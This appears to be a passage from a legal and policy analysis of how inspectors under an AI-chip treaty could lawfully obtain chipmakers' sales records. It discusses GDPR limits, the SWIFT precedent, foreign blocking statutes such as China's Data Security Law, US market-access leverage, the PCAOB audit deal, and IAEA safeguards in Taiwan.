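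A treaty could let governments use the records only to check compliance with the agreement. This limit would have to bind member states as well as inspectors, because the states enforce antitrust law. It would also have to cover requests for the records by private plaintiffs, who can seek three times their losses in US antitrust cases.

A limit on how officials may use reported data can leave the reporting company's own copies unprotected. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the FTC demanded a paper company's copies of its confidential census reports for an antitrust investigation. The US Supreme Court held that the census secrecy rule bound census officials but didn't protect copies in the company's files. Congress protected those copies from legal process the following year. A chip treaty would need the same rule for copies of verification reports.

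A competition regulator should still be able to demand the original invoices under its ordinary powers, as long as it doesn't use the verification report to build its case. If the invoices were protected too, a chipmaker could shield evidence of an illegal scheme by submitting it to an inspector.

Even this narrower rule is hard to enforce, because officials can't forget what they have read. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't use certain information supplied to the European Commission as evidence in their own competition cases, but could consider it when deciding whether to open an investigation. To prevent that use as well, the treaty would have to keep the records away from antitrust officials altogether.

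## Personal data in business records

Sales records also contain information about people, such as the manager who signed a contract or the owner of the company that bought the chips. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies may use this information and where they may send it. The heaviest fines reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a European reseller has good reason to be careful with an inspector's request. But the GDPR affects only a small part of a sales file, because it doesn't protect data about companies. Chinese laws on sending data abroad also restrict some business data.

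### An invoice, field by field

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable "natural person", the legal term for a human being. Its preamble excludes information about companies themselves, including their names and contact details. An employee's name and direct phone number are personal data, even if the employee uses the number only for work. Business information about a sole trader is personal data too, because the trader hasn't formed a separate company.

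Suppose the reseller in the order for 8,000 accelerators is German. This invented example combines the reseller's invoice with the customer's end-user statement. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

| Entry | Example | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Rheintal Systeme GmbH | No |
| Seller's contact | Jana Vogt, direct phone number | Yes |
| Customer and consignee | Northgate Compute Ltd | No |
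| Customer's email | Shared address of the purchasing department | No |
| Goods | 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each | No |
| Serial numbers | 8,000 numbers | Normally no |
| Date and price | 3 March 2026, price per server | No |
| Destination | Data centre in state X | No |
| Haulier | Karl Brandt, sole trader, and his fee | Yes, including the fee |
| Signatory | Daniel Reyes, director of Northgate | Yes |
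| Beneficial owner | Marta Lind, who owns 80 percent of Northgate | Yes |

An inspector can count the chips without any of the personal entries. The price may be a trade secret, but it isn't personal data.

A few entries could become personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company can claim data protection to the extent that its name identifies a person, as the name Marta Lind Ltd would. The Court also ruled in 2023 that a vehicle identification number becomes personal data for someone who can reasonably link it to an individual. The same would apply to a chip's serial number if an individual owned the chip. This should be rare in the MIRI draft's register, because few individuals could afford the clusters it covers.

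It is harder to remove personal data from emails than from invoices because names can appear anywhere in an email. An inspector who asked for a table of shipments would avoid most of this problem.

### What a European seller needs before it can send names

A European company that wants to send personal data abroad has to pass what regulators call a two-step test. It needs a legal basis for the disclosure under Article 6 of the GDPR and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V, which covers transfers to both foreign countries and international organisations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) how the test applies to foreign orders.

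The most obvious legal basis for disclosure is a legal obligation, which under Article 6(3) of the GDPR must come from EU law or the law of a member state. If the US Commerce Department sent Rheintal a subpoena, Rheintal might face penalties in the United States for ignoring it and still have no legal obligation in the GDPR's sense. Without this rule, any foreign legislature could override European data protection by passing a statute.

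The alternative legal grounds for sharing personal data are weak. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate when a public authority is exercising its powers. It accepts that a company can rely on its own "legitimate interests", but only in exceptional cases and after weighing them against the rights of the people concerned. In an earlier opinion on law enforcement requests, it concluded that a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties didn't outweigh those rights.

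Article 48 of the GDPR covers orders from foreign courts and authorities. European countries may recognise or enforce such an order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The agreement also has to allow the foreign authority to approach companies directly. If it provides only for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the request to its own national authority. The European Data Protection Board knew of few agreements that allow direct requests, and its example, a protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, wasn't yet in force in June 2025.

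Article 48 mentions only foreign countries' authorities, so it doesn't seem to cover a letter from an international inspector. This makes little practical difference because the two-step test still applies. A treaty could satisfy both steps by creating a duty to disclose and containing enough safeguards to serve as the ground for transfer. The EDPB expects such a treaty to give people enforceable rights over their data, limit onward transfers, and provide independent supervision and redress.

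The European Commission can also decide that a country or international organisation protects personal data adequately. It made its first such decision for an international organisation in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation. A new inspection body would probably need its own data protection rules to have a chance of receiving one.

Article 49 allows transfers without safeguards or an adequacy decision if they are necessary for "important reasons of public interest". EU law or the law of the company's own member state must recognise that interest, so the US interest in catching smugglers isn't enough by itself. The GDPR's preamble gives exchanges between customs administrations as an example, which lends some support to sharing records of chip shipments. However, the EDPB reads Article 49 narrowly and considers it suitable mainly for occasional transfers. A transfer for an inquiry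 into state X's 20,000 missing chips might qualify, but a monthly report naming contacts and owners probably wouldn't.

A US official could also send the order to an American parent company, which would then ask its German subsidiary for the file. The EDPB says this falls outside Article 48, but the subsidiary would still be transferring personal data and would have to pass both steps.

It would be simpler for German law to require the reseller to report to a German authority. Rheintal would then have a legal obligation that the GDPR recognises, and it wouldn't be sending anything abroad itself. The treaty and its implementing law would still have to authorise the German authority to pass the names to the inspectors.

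### The SWIFT case

The closest precedent involves bank payments. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries messages between banks about international transfers, including the names of the payer and payee. In 2006 it stored every message for 124 days in two centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, each a full backup of the other.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to SWIFT's American centre. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, reports in its *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that SWIFT complied with 64 subpoenas. Under an arrangement it negotiated privately with the Treasury, SWIFT copied messages into a US-owned "black box", which the Treasury then searched. Some of the messages concerned payments entirely within Europe.

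The group of central banks that oversaw SWIFT learned of the transfers in 2002 but considered data protection outside its role. Many of the banks also thought their confidentiality agreements with SWIFT barred them from telling other authorities. The public found out only in June 2006, when the press reported the transfers. In a resolution that July, the European Parliament worried about "large-scale forms of economic and industrial espionage", a risk that chipmakers would also fear.

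The Belgian data protection authority concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had committed a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles. In November, the Article 29 Working Party agreed that the transfers were illegal. It held that the subpoenas did not count as a legal obligation and that people's rights outweighed SWIFT's interest in avoiding US penalties. SWIFT's safeguards included audits by a private firm and checks by its own staff, but the regulators did not accept these as a substitute for independent public supervision.

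SWIFT strongly objected, arguing in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Processing of Personal Data By SWIFT and EU Data Protection Opinion* that it had obeyed mandatory subpoenas for limited data and obtained extraordinary protections. This defence had some success, as the Belgian authority closed its case in December 2008 after finding that SWIFT complied with Belgian law. The 2006 findings are therefore better evidence of how European regulators read the rules than of what would happen to a company that broke them.

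SWIFT also reorganised its network so that, from the beginning of 2010, it no longer stored in the United States messages between European customers. The Treasury now needed Europe's cooperation to get them. The Council of the European Union (2009), which represents the member states' governments, approved the signing of an interim agreement that would apply provisionally from 1 February 2010. The European Parliament had just gained a veto over such agreements, and on 11 February it rejected this one by 378 votes to 196. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Parliament objected to the lack of safeguards for civil liberties.

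The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) with the United States met most of the objections to the subpoenas. Negotiators signed this stronger version in June, and it took effect in August.

| Objection in 2006 | Solution in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A US subpoena creates no legal obligation in Europe | Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request, which then binds SWIFT in the EU as well |
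| SWIFT had no valid ground for the transfer | The EU treats the Treasury's data protection as adequate while it follows the agreement |
| The Treasury could search huge numbers of messages | It may search only for terrorism purposes and needs prior evidence of a link to terrorism |
| Private auditors and SWIFT's staff did the checking | Independent overseers, including an EU appointee, can block searches |
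| Nobody told the people concerned | The Treasury must publish information about the programme, and people can request access through their national regulator |

A subpoena couldn't have provided any of this, because the United States can't create obligations under European law on its own. SWIFT's private arrangement couldn't have either, since a company can't appoint a public regulator or grant people rights against the US government. The agreement also benefited the EU, because the Treasury passes relevant findings to European police and counter-terrorism authorities, according to EU Monitor.

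The checks were weaker in practice. In March 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the Treasury's written requests were too abstract to check properly, although Europol had approved all of them. The agreement also still allowed bulk transfers, and most of its protections applied to later searches of the data. A chip agreement could limit the data before it is shared because, unlike a bank, which has to name the payee to make a payment, a seller can report 8,000 accelerators without naming anyone.

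The SWIFT case also shows that data protection law is a limited obstacle. The United States obtained the records for years without a treaty because SWIFT kept a copy on American soil. A chip designer that keeps its invoices in California would be in a similar position if US officials wanted them. The GDPR's fines would make a European company more reluctant to comply today, but the United States could still order it to hand over copies kept in America.

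### Replacing names with codes

If inspectors only need to count chips, the seller can avoid nearly all of the privacy problem by deleting people's names and direct contact details from the records it shares. It could send its shipment table with company names intact, except for those of sole traders and companies named after their owners. If an inspector might later need a person's name, the seller could replace it with a code and keep the key that links the two, which lawyers call pseudonymisation.

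The Court of Justice considered such codes in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each author's identity with a random code that only the Board could connect to a person.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The coded comments that the Board sent to Deloitte might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the coding or identify who wrote them by cross-checking other sources. In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach because the answer depends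 on who holds the data. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets their definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

The ruling suggests that if Rheintal sent an inspector a code in place of Marta Lind's name, the inspector wouldn't be receiving personal data unless they had a reasonable way to identify her. But a useful treaty would probably let the inspector demand her name when something looked wrong. The Court of Justice restated its earlier rulings that data can be personal for someone who has legal means of obtaining the missing identity from another party. So an inspector with the right to demand her name would arguably hold personal data from the start. Northgate's name could also make the data personal if a public company register listed Lind as its owner. Replacing names with codes would still reduce the damage from a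 leak, but the treaty would need its data protection safeguards anyway.

The Board also lost on the question of notice. The comments were personal data while the Board held them, so it should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive them. Sellers would similarly have to mention the inspection body in their privacy notices, even if they sent it only codes.

### When the inspector needs the owner's name

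Removing people's names from customer records makes front companies harder to detect. Suppose Northgate bought 8,000 accelerators from Rheintal, and another company, Eastmere, bought 12,000 from a reseller in another country. Marta Lind owns both companies, but they have different addresses and directors, and neither declares any chips. Without her name, an inspector would see two unrelated buyers and overlook a possible explanation for all 20,000 missing chips.

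A code could preserve the connection if one office assigned the same code to Lind in both sellers' reports. But the code wouldn't tell the inspector that she was a relative of state X's defence minister, or that prosecutors had already charged her with smuggling. To learn that, the inspector needs her name, but probably still doesn't need the names of Jana Vogt and Karl Brandt.

EU law leaves room for inspectors to see personal data in chipmakers' customer records. In November 2022, the Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions on privacy, but not that the public needed to see the names. The ruling left the authorities' access in place. A treaty that gave inspectors an owner's name in confidence, for a stated reason, would be much easier to defend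 than a public chip register with owners' names. If inspectors read the records at the seller's premises, the seller could also mask the other names.

However, the seller may not know who owns the customer. The American rule of November 2026 makes exporters report their customers' ultimate parents, but a parent can be another company rather than a person. The EDPB warns that a business can't use its legitimate interests to justify stockpiling personal data for law enforcement when doing so is unrelated to its own activities. So if inspectors want European resellers to record every customer's beneficial owner, national or EU law should explicitly require it.

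That law should also address the risk of alerting suspects. Under the GDPR, Lind can ordinarily ask Rheintal who has received her data, and an honest answer could reveal the inquiry. Article 23 allows EU and national legislators to restrict this right in order to protect inspections, but a company can't exempt itself. Even with such a law, the name on the form might be that of someone Lind had paid to pose as the owner.

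## Which state can compel a foreign chipmaker

The companies involved in one chip sale are often in several countries, and no government can force all of them to hand over their records. Under international law, a state may often make rules about conduct abroad, but it can't send officials to enforce them in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out both principles in the *Lotus* case (1927). So the US Congress could pass a law requiring every chipmaker in the world to report its sales, but American officials couldn't enter an office in Shenzhen to collect the reports without China's consent.

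A state also needs some connection to the conduct it regulates. The least controversial connection is territory. Malaysia, for example, can regulate any server factory in Malaysia, whoever owns it. A state can also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. More controversially, it can sometimes apply its law to foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. A government could argue on this ground that hidden chips in another country threaten its security, but winning that argument wouldn't get it any customer records.

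### One sale in four places

Suppose an American company designs the 8,000 accelerators, a Taiwanese foundry makes them, the designer's Singapore subsidiary issues the invoice, and a factory in Malaysia builds them into servers. Using Singapore only for the invoice would be normal. According to Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore made up about 18 percent of its revenue, but goods shipped there made up less than 2 percent.

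| Record | Government with direct power | How the United States could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's orders and customer files | United States | Subpoena or reporting rule |
| Foundry's production figures | Taiwan | Reporting condition, such as the January 2025 foundry rule |
| Singapore subsidiary's invoice | Singapore | Order to the American parent |
| Server factory's delivery papers | Malaysia | Order to the factory's parent if it is American, otherwise a condition on the supply of chips |

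The United States can compel the most records because the designer is American and can get its subsidiary's files. It also has leverage over the later steps through the licences that the November 2026 rule requires for Singapore and Malaysia.

The other three governments can demand records held on their own territory, mainly under export control and customs laws. They would find it harder to use a local subsidiary to get records from its parent company. Singapore could order the subsidiary to produce its own invoices, but the subsidiary may have no right to see the parent company's worldwide customer list.

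A criminal case in Singapore shows how soon a government can need other states' help to trace servers. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister said the government didn't know whether that was their final destination and had asked the Malaysian and American authorities for help.

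A Chinese vendor's sale inside China is simpler but much worse for an inspector. If Huawei sells 8,000 accelerators made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry, to a cloud company in Guizhou, the vendor, foundry, buyer, chips and records are all in China. Only China can enforce a demand for the records. The United States has claimed some power to regulate such chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's accelerators could violate its export controls, because their makers had probably relied on American technology, but the warning gave it no way to obtain the sales records.

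Some evidence about Chinese chips exists outside China. TSMC made processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up in Huawei accelerators, apparently without knowing it. It stopped in 2024, when it cut off the customer that had ordered them. Its production records would give an upper limit on the number of those dies, but not on the number Chinese foundries have made since.

### How American courts reach records held abroad

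American courts can compel a company to produce documents it controls, even if they are held abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld a subpoena for the records of Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company with an American subsidiary. The company faced a fine of $50,000 for each day it refused to comply. Switzerland then seized some of the documents to stop them from leaving the country. In 1984 another appeals court upheld $1.8 million in fines against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank whose Miami branch had received a subpoena for records in the Caribbean.

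A branch is legally part of the company that runs it, and a parent company usually controls its subsidiaries' files. Subsidiaries don't usually control their parent's files, so a court would need evidence that TSMC's Arizona subsidiary could get the Taiwanese parent's records before ordering it to produce them. A court could order the parent to produce them only if it had jurisdiction over the parent.

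Even when the company controls the records, foreign law may forbid it to hand them over. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), in which people injured in an Iowa plane crash sued two French manufacturers. The manufacturers argued that French law barred them from disclosing evidence and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask foreign authorities to collect evidence. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a foreign statute doesn't remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. It told judges to consider comity, or respect for other countries' laws and interests, and pointed to five factors to weigh.

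| Factor | A foreign vendor's shipment list for state X |
|---|---|
| Importance of the documents | High if no other record shows the shipments |
| How specific the request is | One country and one year is easier to defend than every sale |
| Where the information originated | Outside the United States, which counts against the order |
| Other ways to get it | A working treaty channel counts against the order |
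| Interests of the two countries | Catching treaty violations or smuggling, against foreign secrecy or security |

In 2019 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced subpoenas against three Chinese banks. Prosecutors suspected that a Hong Kong front company had moved more than $100 million for a North Korean state bank, and they wanted records held in China. Two of the banks had American branches. The third had only correspondent accounts, which foreign banks keep at American banks to make dollar payments, but the Patriot Act lets officials demand foreign records related to these accounts.

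China objected that the prosecutors should have used its legal assistance agreement with the United States. The courts thought this was unlikely to work, given China's poor record of answering earlier requests. They gave great weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear programme, and found that the banks' fear of punishment in China didn't outweigh it. The appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day for each bank.

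This reasoning could help officials investigating a particular Chinese chip buyer. Like the Nvidia subpoenas, it would help less with a routine count, which starts without a suspect. The fines also worked as a threat because the banks had something to lose in the United States. A Chinese chipmaker that sold only in China could ignore such an order.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies that provide communications, data storage or computing services to the public to produce their users' messages and account records, whatever country they store them in. It does not cover a chipmaker's own invoices. Officials could use the Act to ask a cloud company about its cloud customers, or perhaps for a chipmaker's emails on that company's servers, but they would still need a warrant, subpoena or court order. The control test already applies to ordinary sales records stored abroad.

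### China's laws against answering foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law counts any record of information as data, including invoices and customer lists. A company that violates the article can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence.

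The European Union tested this law when it investigated Nuctech, a Chinese maker of airport and port scanners. In April 2024, European Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies searched the company's premises in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked a court to suspend the inspection and the data requests, saying that obeying could be a crime in China.

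In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused to suspend a Commission inspection decision and the related demand that two European subsidiaries of a Chinese company hand over employee mailboxes stored in China. He reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU if their conduct may have substantial effects on the European market. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by moving their data abroad. He found that the subsidiaries hadn't shown that they couldn't open the mailboxes from Europe, or that they had asked China for permission. He also judged the decision's validity under EU law, not Chinese law.

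These were interim rulings. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), a second judge refused the companies' appeal in March 2025, mainly because they hadn't proved that compliance would cause serious and irreparable harm. The main case was still pending in June 2026. If the Commission wins, European officials will have a strong argument for demanding any file that a vendor's European office can open, wherever the server is.

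China's State Council responded in April 2026 with Decree 835, which lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure an improper use of power over people or conduct in China. According to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*, the factors include whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the matter and whether the measure harms China's security or development interests. After such a declaration, nobody may obey the measure or help enforce it without the ministry's permission. Foreign companies that help can be put on a list of "malicious entities", which may lead to frozen assets or trade bans, and Chinese companies can sue for their losses.

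The ministry used the decree against the Nuctech investigation on 15 May 2026. It accused the EU of seeking "excessive and unnecessary" information, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* quotes the Commission's reply, which called its requests "standard measures". In August the ministry issued a similar order about the EU's investigation of the retailer JD.com. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports a complaint that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China. The JD.com order is closer to the case of chip sales because the banks, like a chip vendor, were third parties with records about someone else's business.

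Much of this dates from 2021, when China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules and the country adopted its law against foreign sanctions. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) traces the development through the March 2025 regulations that put that law into practice. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) similarly describes the 2026 decrees as organising and expanding existing tools. However, China now issues formal orders against requests for information. Previously, a company citing Article 36 had to persuade a foreign court that the danger was real, but a company in Nuctech's position could now show the court a published order.

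Neither Article 36 nor Decree 835 clearly covers an international inspector. Article 36 refers to foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies. Decree 835 targets actions by "a foreign country", according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). But a companion regulation on supply chains, Decree 834, also allows countermeasures against international organisations (CGTN, 2026). It also provides for consequences for anyone who breaks Chinese rules when collecting supply chain information in China, and White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* warns that the decree doesn't define an "investigation". China's controls on exporting "important data" and state secrets apply no matter who receives the information, and officials could easily decide that a count of the country's AI chips belongs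 in either category.

An inspector who wrote directly to Huawei would probably get nothing. China could remove the obstacle by joining an agreement and approving the disclosures, since its restrictions on disclosure all allow for official permission. China also doesn't reject jurisdiction over foreign conduct in principle. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that Decree 835 expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction.

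A recent arbitration case suggests one form such permission might take. A Chinese AI company settled a dispute with an American competitor by promising to submit its source code for outside review. China then restricted exports of the technology and refused a licence. The company offered to let reviewers examine the code in China, but the American arbitrator rejected the offer and awarded the competitor $70 million. *中国数据主权里程碑式案件* (冯 and 高, 2026), which relies largely on the Chinese company's lawyers, reports that a Chinese court refused to enforce the award in October 2026. Source code is more sensitive than a shipment list, so a company might well be able to offer inspectors similar in-country access to its invoices.

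### French, Korean and Taiwanese law

France's blocking statute, passed in 1968 and strengthened in 1980, forbids French companies and residents from giving foreign public authorities economic or commercial information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. A second provision forbids anyone from seeking or supplying such information as evidence for foreign legal proceedings. An individual who violates the statute faces up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €18,000.

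A French reseller's customer list is plainly commercial information, but prosecutors have rarely used the statute. In the best-known conviction, from 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000 for seeking information for an American lawsuit. American judges often conclude that the risk of punishment is small. Both provisions also make an exception for international agreements, so a treaty authorising the disclosure would remove the problem.

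South Korea's industrial technology law requires companies to report, or get approval for, exports of "national core technologies", which include advanced memory designs and manufacturing methods. An ordinary list of customers and quantities isn't one of these technologies, but a production record that revealed a process or its yield (the share of chips that work) might be. Samsung or SK Hynix would want a ruling from the trade ministry before sending such a record.

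Taiwan's National Security Act has covered economic espionage since 2022. It forbids anyone to disclose trade secrets about listed core technologies, including the most advanced chip manufacturing, for the benefit of a foreign state or a body it controls. Offenders face five to 12 years in prison. Taiwan's general Trade Secrets Act protects a wider range of information, including information used in sales as well as production, but it punishes unauthorised disclosure, not compliance with a lawful order.

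| Law | Does it cover sales data? | Does it bar giving them to an international body? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 36 | Yes, if stored in China | Not in so many words, though other data and secrecy laws may |
| China, Decree 835 | Yes, if an order covers the request | Unclear, since it targets foreign states' measures |
| France, blocking statute | Yes, if disclosure could harm important national interests | Unclear, but a treaty can authorise it |
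| South Korea, industrial technology law | Usually no | Only if the file contains protected technology |
| Taiwan, National Security Act | Usually no | Probably not, unless a foreign state controls the body |

### When market access replaces jurisdiction

A government that can't send officials into a foreign factory can still refuse to do business with it. In the chip trade, the United States has used this method more than any other government, mostly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

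TSMC's factories in Taiwan use machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. When such machines are themselves products of listed American technology, the foreign direct product rule can bring chips made with them under US regulations, even if the designer, foundry and buyer are all foreign. Whether it does depends on further conditions, such as the chip's performance, its destination and where the customer is headquartered. The foundry needs an American licence to ship a chip that meets these conditions. If it ships without one, the United States can fine it or stop its suppliers from selling it machines and spare parts.

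The United States claims far-reaching jurisdiction under its foreign direct product rule, since a chip's only American connection may be a machine bought years earlier, but foundries comply anyway. When the United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers.

The November 2026 rule had a similarly quick effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* cites two unnamed people who said TSMC had told customers it would halt affected orders for chips made with 16-nanometre or smaller processes unless they had American licences. Chinese designers could generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new regulations. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*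 cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for some designers outside China while it checked whether they complied.

The two people told Reuters that, under its guidance, TSMC would look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe and elsewhere. If the account is right, TSMC is now collecting much of the ownership information that inspectors would need to find front companies, and the United States got it to do so without a Taiwanese court order.

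A state can use market access as leverage only over companies that want it. Huawei and SMIC have been under American restrictions for years, so threatening to cut them off would achieve little. Such threats can also provoke retaliation. Chinese authorities could try to use Decree 835 to punish TSMC, which has a factory in Nanjing, for enforcing American rules against Chinese customers. Each new threat also gives foreign companies another reason to replace American machines, though replacing the most advanced ones would take years.

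### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The United States has already used market access to inspect confidential business records in China. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American exchange. Auditors' working papers, which show how they checked the accounts, typically include samples of sales contracts, invoices and letters from customers. By the early 2020s, more than 200 Chinese companies had American listings.

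China wouldn't let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect auditors in China. It argued that foreign inspections violated its sovereignty and that audit papers might contain state secrets. A 2009 rule required auditors to keep the papers in China, and a revised securities law that took effect in 2020 prohibited foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly on Chinese territory.

Legal orders achieved little. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks for withholding papers in fraud investigations. A judge suspended four of them from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but they appealed and settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement between regulators produced some documents for investigations but did not lead to regular inspections.

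Congress changed its approach after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. It didn't order any Chinese auditor to produce anything. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

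In December 2021 the PCAOB formally reported that it couldn't inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The following August it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let it choose which auditors and audits to examine, read the complete audit papers, keep information it needed and interview staff. The Chinese regulator, describing the agreement slightly differently, said the PCAOB would get the papers through Chinese authorities, which would also take part in interviews, and that data such as personal information would go through a special procedure. The PCAOB could therefore claim full access while China claimed that it still controlled its territory.

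More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its earlier finding, which halted the process toward delisting. The inspections seem to have been real, since the inspectors reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined.

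The agreement looks a little less complete because five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had already said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They announced this on 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, and cited cost and low trading volumes. But their audit papers were probably among the most sensitive, and once the companies had left, China no longer needed to let American inspectors see future ones.

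Access continues, though Washington is scrutinising the agreement more closely. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai in October 2026 and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing. The American side repeated that it wouldn't lower its standards and that continued full access was key to cooperation, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

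This is the best evidence that China will let foreign officials read commercial files on its territory. It did so once refusal carried a severe and nearly automatic penalty and the terms gave its own officials a visible role. A chip inspector would have less leverage, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, whereas Huawei isn't listed in New York and can't freely buy American chips. Access to advanced chips might give Chinese cloud companies a comparable incentive, but it would do much less to persuade a government that wanted to hide its own chip production.

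### Each state compels its own vendors

A treaty could avoid most of these conflicts by having each government collect records on its own territory and pass them to the international body. In the four-country sale, the United States would collect records from the designer, Singapore from the subsidiary and Malaysia from the server factory. Taiwan would collect them from the foundry, if the treaty could include Taiwan. No company would have to obey a foreign order, and laws such as the French blocking statute could recognise the treaty.

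The arrangement depends on each government wanting to find the truth. China could leave a military customer out of Huawei's records before passing them on, and the United States could do the same with Nvidia's domestic sales. A treaty can make this a violation, but an inspector would need other evidence to detect it, such as a factory visit or records of imported equipment.

Resellers could also register in a state outside the treaty and refuse to say where their chips went. Members could respond by forbidding their own vendors to supply any reseller that didn't accept the reporting rules. This would again use market access as leverage, but with a group of countries applying it instead of one. It should work reasonably well as long as members make nearly all of the best chips.

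### Inspecting Taiwan without recognising it

Taiwan is a harder problem because it may want to cooperate but be unable to join an agreement. Most arms control treaties are open only to states. Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and Beijing, which claims the island as part of China, opposes its membership of organisations meant for states. Because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, inspectors under an agreement without Taiwan would have no direct access to the most useful production records.

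The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with the same difficulty for more than 50 years. Its safeguards are inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Taiwan had a safeguards agreement with the agency from 1969 and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In December 1971, the agency's board recognised the People's Republic as China's only representative, and Taiwan lost its membership.

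The inspections continued, and the IAEA relies on the 1969 agreement and a 1971 three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. It lists the island as "Taiwan, China" and treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. Taiwan declares its nuclear material, inspectors visit its facilities, and the agency publishes conclusions about it every year alongside those for states. Taiwan has also accepted the agency's stronger inspection measures from the 1990s.

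The United States gave nuclear safeguards in Taiwan much of their force. It supplied reactors and fuel, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with Taiwan requires the safeguards to continue. Inspections alone didn't end Taiwan's interest in nuclear weapons. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist had given the CIA evidence of secret nuclear work, the United States pressured the government into closing a research reactor that could have produced plutonium.

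A chip agreement could take the same legal form. The international body would sign an arrangement with the authorities in Taiwan, perhaps with the United States as a third party, and the text would not address whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan could then pass its own law requiring TSMC to report. Another model is the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

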